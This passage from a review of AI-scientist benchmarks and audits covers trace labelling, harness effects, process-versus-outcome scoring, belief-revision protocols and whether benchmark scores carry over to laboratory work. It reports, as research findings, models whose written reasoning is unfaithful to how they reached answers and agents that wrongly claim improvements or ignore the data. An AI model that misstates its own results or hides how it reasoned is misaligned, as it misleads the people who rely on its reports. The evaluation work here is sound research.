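Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts review the labels on 25 traces. The experts agreed with the labelling model on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. But they judged nearly every label correct, and two reviewers who each approved 96% of labels at random would also agree about 92% of the time. The experts' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was only 0.067. They agreed that errors were rare but hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure that allows for such lopsided data, which gives 0.853.

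Reviewing the labels is also a poor way to find arrows that the labelling model failed to draw, and a missing arrow is what makes evidence count as unused. The model was told to leave out an arrow if it was unsure. It also read the trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a connection between a result and a much later decision. The paper's own example of unused evidence is a list of 20 candidate molecules that an agent receives and, according to the paper, never consults. But three messages later the agent writes that it is "looking back at the isomers list" to pick out certain candidates.

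Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models' answers followed a bias that their written reasoning never mentioned, and says later work found the same in current reasoning models. A model can also use a result without writing that it did. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models seldom wrote down a disciplined cycle of testing and revision, but weaker evidence about how they reached their answers.

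### Model and harness

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether success depended more on the model or on the harness. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate questions and used that estimate, along with other factors, to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance they could explain, the type and size of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

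The study concludes that better harnesses can't repair the reasoning. But the shares it reports depend on what it compared, which was three models of very different strength in two rather similar harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on whether the harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier run. On tasks that require hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. The last steps of a failed run cut success to 12% or less in two of these domains. The researchers attribute this to agents sticking to earlier mistakes. But in the ion task, replaying a failed run also uses up some of the limited sample, so the agent may have had too little left to recover.

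### A newer audit

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) audited 119 existing runs in October 2026, including runs by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The tasks involved engineering research, such as training a small language model for a particular test within ten hours, rather than discovering a hidden law.

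Their method depends less on the agent's own account. A language model extracts statements and actions from the record, and a program discards any extract that isn't an exact quotation. A statement counts as supported or contradicted only if the evidence came from an action the agent actually carried out. When evidence contradicted a research idea, GPT-5.6 repaired the idea or explained its failure 43% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 67% of the time. These are shares of contradicted ideas, unlike the earlier 26%.

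Agents still misjudged their own results. Shi and colleagues could check this in two groups of tasks that logged the true outcome of experiments. When agents said that a change to a training program had beaten their best result so far, they were right 16% of the time. For chip designs, they were right 29% of the time, while 31% of the experiments they made no claim about were real improvements. In the training task, 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. Rerunning the same setup in that task changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so the agents were often responding to noise.

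The audit also scored models on whether their experiments answered questions they had stated. Opus 5 scored 8% and GPT-5.5 scored 51%. Shi and colleagues attribute such low scores to records that leave out the model's reasoning, and say their method can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from no reasoning.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such audits. The case for judging the process is that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may have memorized the answer, relied on a misleading correlation, or made errors that cancelled out. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes an agent that ran irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the answer by chance. It received a perfect score for the task but 0.38 for its process. Over 13,641 trials, the correlation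 between task and process scores was 0.47.

Results from LUCA show that models can make similarly good predictions after gathering very different amounts of evidence. On networks of 640 genes, Sonnet 4.6 tested 526 genes and scored 93% on predicting the effects of new interventions, while DeepSeek V3.1 tested 16 and scored 92%. Predicting no change would have scored 67%, so these scores are weak evidence of which model understood more of its network.

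A process score may merely restate the outcome or reflect the judge's opinions. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tests whether such a score helps predict a later consequence when the outcome and cost are already known. Scores from four small judge models did not measurably improve the prediction, but scores from a larger one, Qwen3 32B, did. A process score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it.

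Written reasoning isn't always faithful, so *GroundEval* (2026) recommends scoring a model's actions instead, which avoids part of the problem. Evaluators can also ask a second question with a checkable answer, as the gene-network test does by requiring a diagnosis before the repair. The diagnosis exposes a wrong belief without anyone reading the model's reasoning, though it can't show how the belief arose.

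### Making belief revision explicit

If models lose track of evidence, a harness could make them keep a record of it. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, and refuted once it falls to 0.2. A permanent log records every change.

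They tried this with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystals, such as which structure a computer model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It raised the probability of another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. The log shows which result caused each change.

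An agent with the same model and a planning harness spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison used three runs of each agent and is close to circular, because only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi don't show that the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. The agent using the protocol also sets its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis it started above 0.7 ended up supported, which could mean that it judged well at the start or that it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough.

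The protocol also leaves the agent to work out what each hypothesis predicts, which is the step where models failed in the gene-network records. *EvoSCM* (2026) addresses that step by keeping several competing structural causal models, each of which makes predictions that an experiment can contradict. Yu and colleagues tested a harness that checks each new hypothesis against all the earlier results as well as the later ones. There is better evidence that this harness helps in practice, because accuracy improved on NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics.

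Filbry and colleagues doubt that strict harnesses are still necessary, because reasoning models that updated their own beliefs did about as well as a system that fixed most of the calculation for them. They would still keep a written record of the models' beliefs. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for related probabilities within one conversation, its answers contradicted one another in 10% of cases. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers from the models they tested usually contradicted one another in more than half of cases.

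## Do the scores carry over to laboratory science?

A better harness can raise a model's score on NewtonBench, but the benchmark's laws are invented, so discovering them is not useful in itself. The scores matter for science only if models that do well in invented worlds also tend to do well at real research. This is a question of construct validity, the term psychologists use for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

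### What the scores should correlate with

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the idea with tests of mathematics. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. But if scores on a mathematics benchmark are as closely related to scores on a geography quiz as to scores on another mathematics benchmark, all three may measure only a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A test has discriminant validity if its scores are more closely related to scores on tests of the same ability than to scores on tests of other abilities. A test of experimental discovery should therefore predict success at other discovery tasks better than an ordinary exam does.

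*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed as closely with benchmarks of another, such as knowledge, as they did with each other. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites Kearns's analysis of a public leaderboard, in which a single factor explained 72% of the variation shared by the tests, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks, so their results don't cover tests in which a model runs experiments.

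The published scores for those tests allow only a rough comparison. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 partly solved research problems from six fields, with simulators to experiment on. Four of the models it tested also have official ARC-AGI-3 scores, and both benchmarks rank them in the same order: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. However, this is also roughly the order in which the models came out, newest first. Newer models are better at most things, so the match is weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure a shared ability specific to discovery.

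Success at one set of games doesn't always carry over even to another set of games. The Prime Agent harness had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it didn't improve Opus 5's results on DiG-bench's hardest games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many simulated environments that many short games resemble ones used in training. If they are right, part of the rise in game scores comes from training on similar games.

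*Scientist World* (2026) compares models' scores with the quality of their research. The models either improve existing code or design something from scratch, and some are much better at one than the other. Ratings of their research, made separately from the scores, correlated with the scores at 0.89. Computing time and the number of turns explained at most 2% of the variation in scores, so the leading models did not score higher just by working longer.

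### Accurate predictions with little insight

In EurekaBench, an agent has four hours to explain a puzzling observation, such as how an Antarctic ice shelf deforms. It submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Two language models then judge which of the benchmark's 306 scientific insights follow from the agent's explanations. One insight for the ice shelf is why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched.

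GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% for predictions, close to the 48.8% that the scientists' own solutions scored, but 29.4% for insights, where those solutions scored 69.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest insight score of the seven models, 42.4%. Every model except Astra broke a basic constraint of the field on more than half of the problems.

The comparison favours the scientists. Their solutions are the current state of published research, which had no four-hour limit. Some of the insight questions are also based on their findings, and an agent that discovered something else of value would get no credit for it. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the questions in advance on two problems, the contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. So some of the shortfall comes from not knowing which questions mattered, though working that out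 is part of a scientist's job.

Predictions and insights were only weakly related across individual results, with a Kendall's τ of 0.20, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. But the seven models' average scores on the two measures were closely related, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The two measures therefore rank the models in much the same order, but an accurate prediction on one problem is weak evidence that the model understood it.

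### When real data let models answer from memory

Real data makes a test more like science, but also easier to answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied 18 questions about which genes are active in individual cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it.

Zhang and Li then edited the data files, either removing the evidence for the right answer or changing it to support a different one. In only 41% of cases, an agent answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was changed. One agent, asked to name the gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels, noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered PECAM1 anyway. Hiding the gene names on ten tasks raised the share of runs that followed the changed evidence from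 58% to 93%.

The 41% is a harsh measure, because a biologist whose data contradicted a well-established marker might reasonably suspect a mislabelled file, and an agent that did so would get no credit. But the test shows that 95% accuracy on real data can be poor evidence that a model used the data.

### Simulated counterparts of real laboratories

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) combines real records with experiments that the model designs. It tested 13 models in November 2026 on 52 tasks from the physical sciences, the life sciences and engineering. Each task starts at a chosen point in a real laboratory's work. The model receives the notebooks, data and tentative conclusions the laboratory had by then, and a judge compares the model's final report with what the laboratory later found.

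The model being tested describes each experiment in ordinary language. A second language model, the TwinLab agent, stands in for a real laboratory. If the laboratory ran that experiment, the agent looks up the result. If not, the agent runs a program built from the laboratory's data, for example by fitting a physical model to its measurements. Experiments use up a budget, counted in units such as laboratory days, and some materials can't be replaced.

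The judge marks each report out of 100, but a report that misses full credit on any essential point scores zero. These are some of the averages, with all models at high reasoning effort:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.6 |

Small differences in score mean little, since one model's average ranged from 15.9 to 21.9 over three runs. Replaying a successful route from the records scored 97.8 on average, so the tasks are solvable. But Wan and Zhu give no scores for scientists working under the same conditions.

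The ranking of Opus 5.5, Sol and Astra on TwinLab-Bench is the reverse of their ranking on ACED-REPAIR's invented systems. The gaps on TwinLab-Bench are too small to be sure the order really reversed, but a lead on invented systems evidently doesn't guarantee a lead on TwinLab-Bench.

To check that answers came from the experiments, Wan and Zhu changed the true state of the laboratory in 11 cases but left everything the model read at the start unchanged. The new cause of the problem was one scientists had documented elsewhere. A model answering from memory would be wrong, as it would be with an altered law. In one case, the model never ran an experiment that could reveal the change. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion followed the new state. In the remaining two, it got only the direction right or didn't verify its conclusion. Ten cases are few, but this is stronger evidence of inference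 than a high score alone. When Opus 5.5 could run no experiments, it also passed none of the 33 tasks whose starting files lacked the decisive data.

The simulated laboratories seem fairly accurate. About 76% of the results came from the records or from programs calibrated on the same laboratory's data. When Wan and Zhu hid some real measurements in three tasks and rebuilt the programs without them, the median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions outside the recorded range.

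The kinds of mistakes models make in invented worlds may carry over to laboratory problems better than the models' rankings do. Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments, and in seven of these it had accepted a mechanism without testing it. Opus 4.7 in DiscoverPhysics and the models in the gene-network study also ran too few experiments that could distinguish between possible mechanisms. Doubling the experiment budget for 21 failed runs of Opus 5.5 rescued only two.

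A written exam would have missed some of what Opus 5.5 could do. The model wrote a plan before each run, then earned 87% of the marks for decisions the plan stated in full and 62% for decisions the plan didn't mention.

### What invented worlds leave out

Most invented worlds come with a list of variables, so the model doesn't have to work out which ones matter. This was part of Wiemann and colleagues' objection to NewtonBench. In one TwinLab-Bench task, a protein reading came from soap in the buffer solution instead of from the cells, so an experimenter who considered only the cells would never find the source.

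Instruments in invented worlds may be imprecise, but they are seldom faulty. Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct the error from a pipette that always delivers too little. Repeating the measurement only makes the wrong result look more reliable. In another TwinLab-Bench task, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% low because a one-microlitre transfer delivers only about 70% of the sample. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out as the cause, and never tested that transfer.

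A game has a goal even when the player isn't told what it is, and the player finds out when it has won. A scientist has to decide which question is worth asking and when the evidence is good enough. In some TwinLab-Bench tasks, the correct answer is that the question can't be settled within the budget.

A failed experiment in most invented worlds also wastes little time and few resources. In a laboratory, a badly planned experiment can take weeks or use up the last of a sample. TwinLab-Bench imitates these constraints with budgets and scarce materials, but it leaves out the physical work, so it doesn't test whether a model could run the equipment.

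ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 games, acknowledged such limits after Astra's near-perfect result. It wrote that the benchmark has "a tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world. It also said that a near-perfect score does not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

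### Calculating from a theory and finding one

Models do far better when the theory is already known. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for under $3 each on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

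These problems apply known methods to new cases. In one, the solver has to calculate a quantity in black hole physics for a four-dimensional spacetime, which an earlier paper had calculated for a five-dimensional one. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. In a hidden environment, the solver instead has to work out the equations from the results.

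The only problem Astra missed was of this second kind, and no other model solved it either. The models were given a curve and had to find a differential equation that would produce it. This result fits the idea that finding a law is harder for models than using one, but it is only one problem, and Chandra and colleagues say its solution depends partly on a play on words.

They also ask why AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics but made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They answer that a well-defined calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned that question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, agents are poor judges of which problems are interesting and seldom switch to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard. They acknowledge that they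 can't quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

### Two forecasts

One view is that success in controlled worlds is an early sign of scientific ability. Battleday and colleagues regard the ability to make discoveries through experiments as central to scientific progress, and a model that can't find the rules of a short game seems unlikely to find those of a cell. Scores can also rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so the best score of 45 on TwinLab-Bench may soon be beaten.

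Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from AI research. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This supports the claim that there is a gap, but showing that it is growing would require results from several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

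The results on TwinLab-Bench suggest that easily checked answers aren't the whole explanation. Its judge can check every report against what the laboratory later found, yet the best model scores 45. The model has to choose its own methods and question its own instruments, which few games require. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and marking, we can't tell which forecast is right by comparing 45 with a game score. A better test would be to run successive models on both kinds of benchmark and see whether those that improve at the games also improve in the simulated laboratories.
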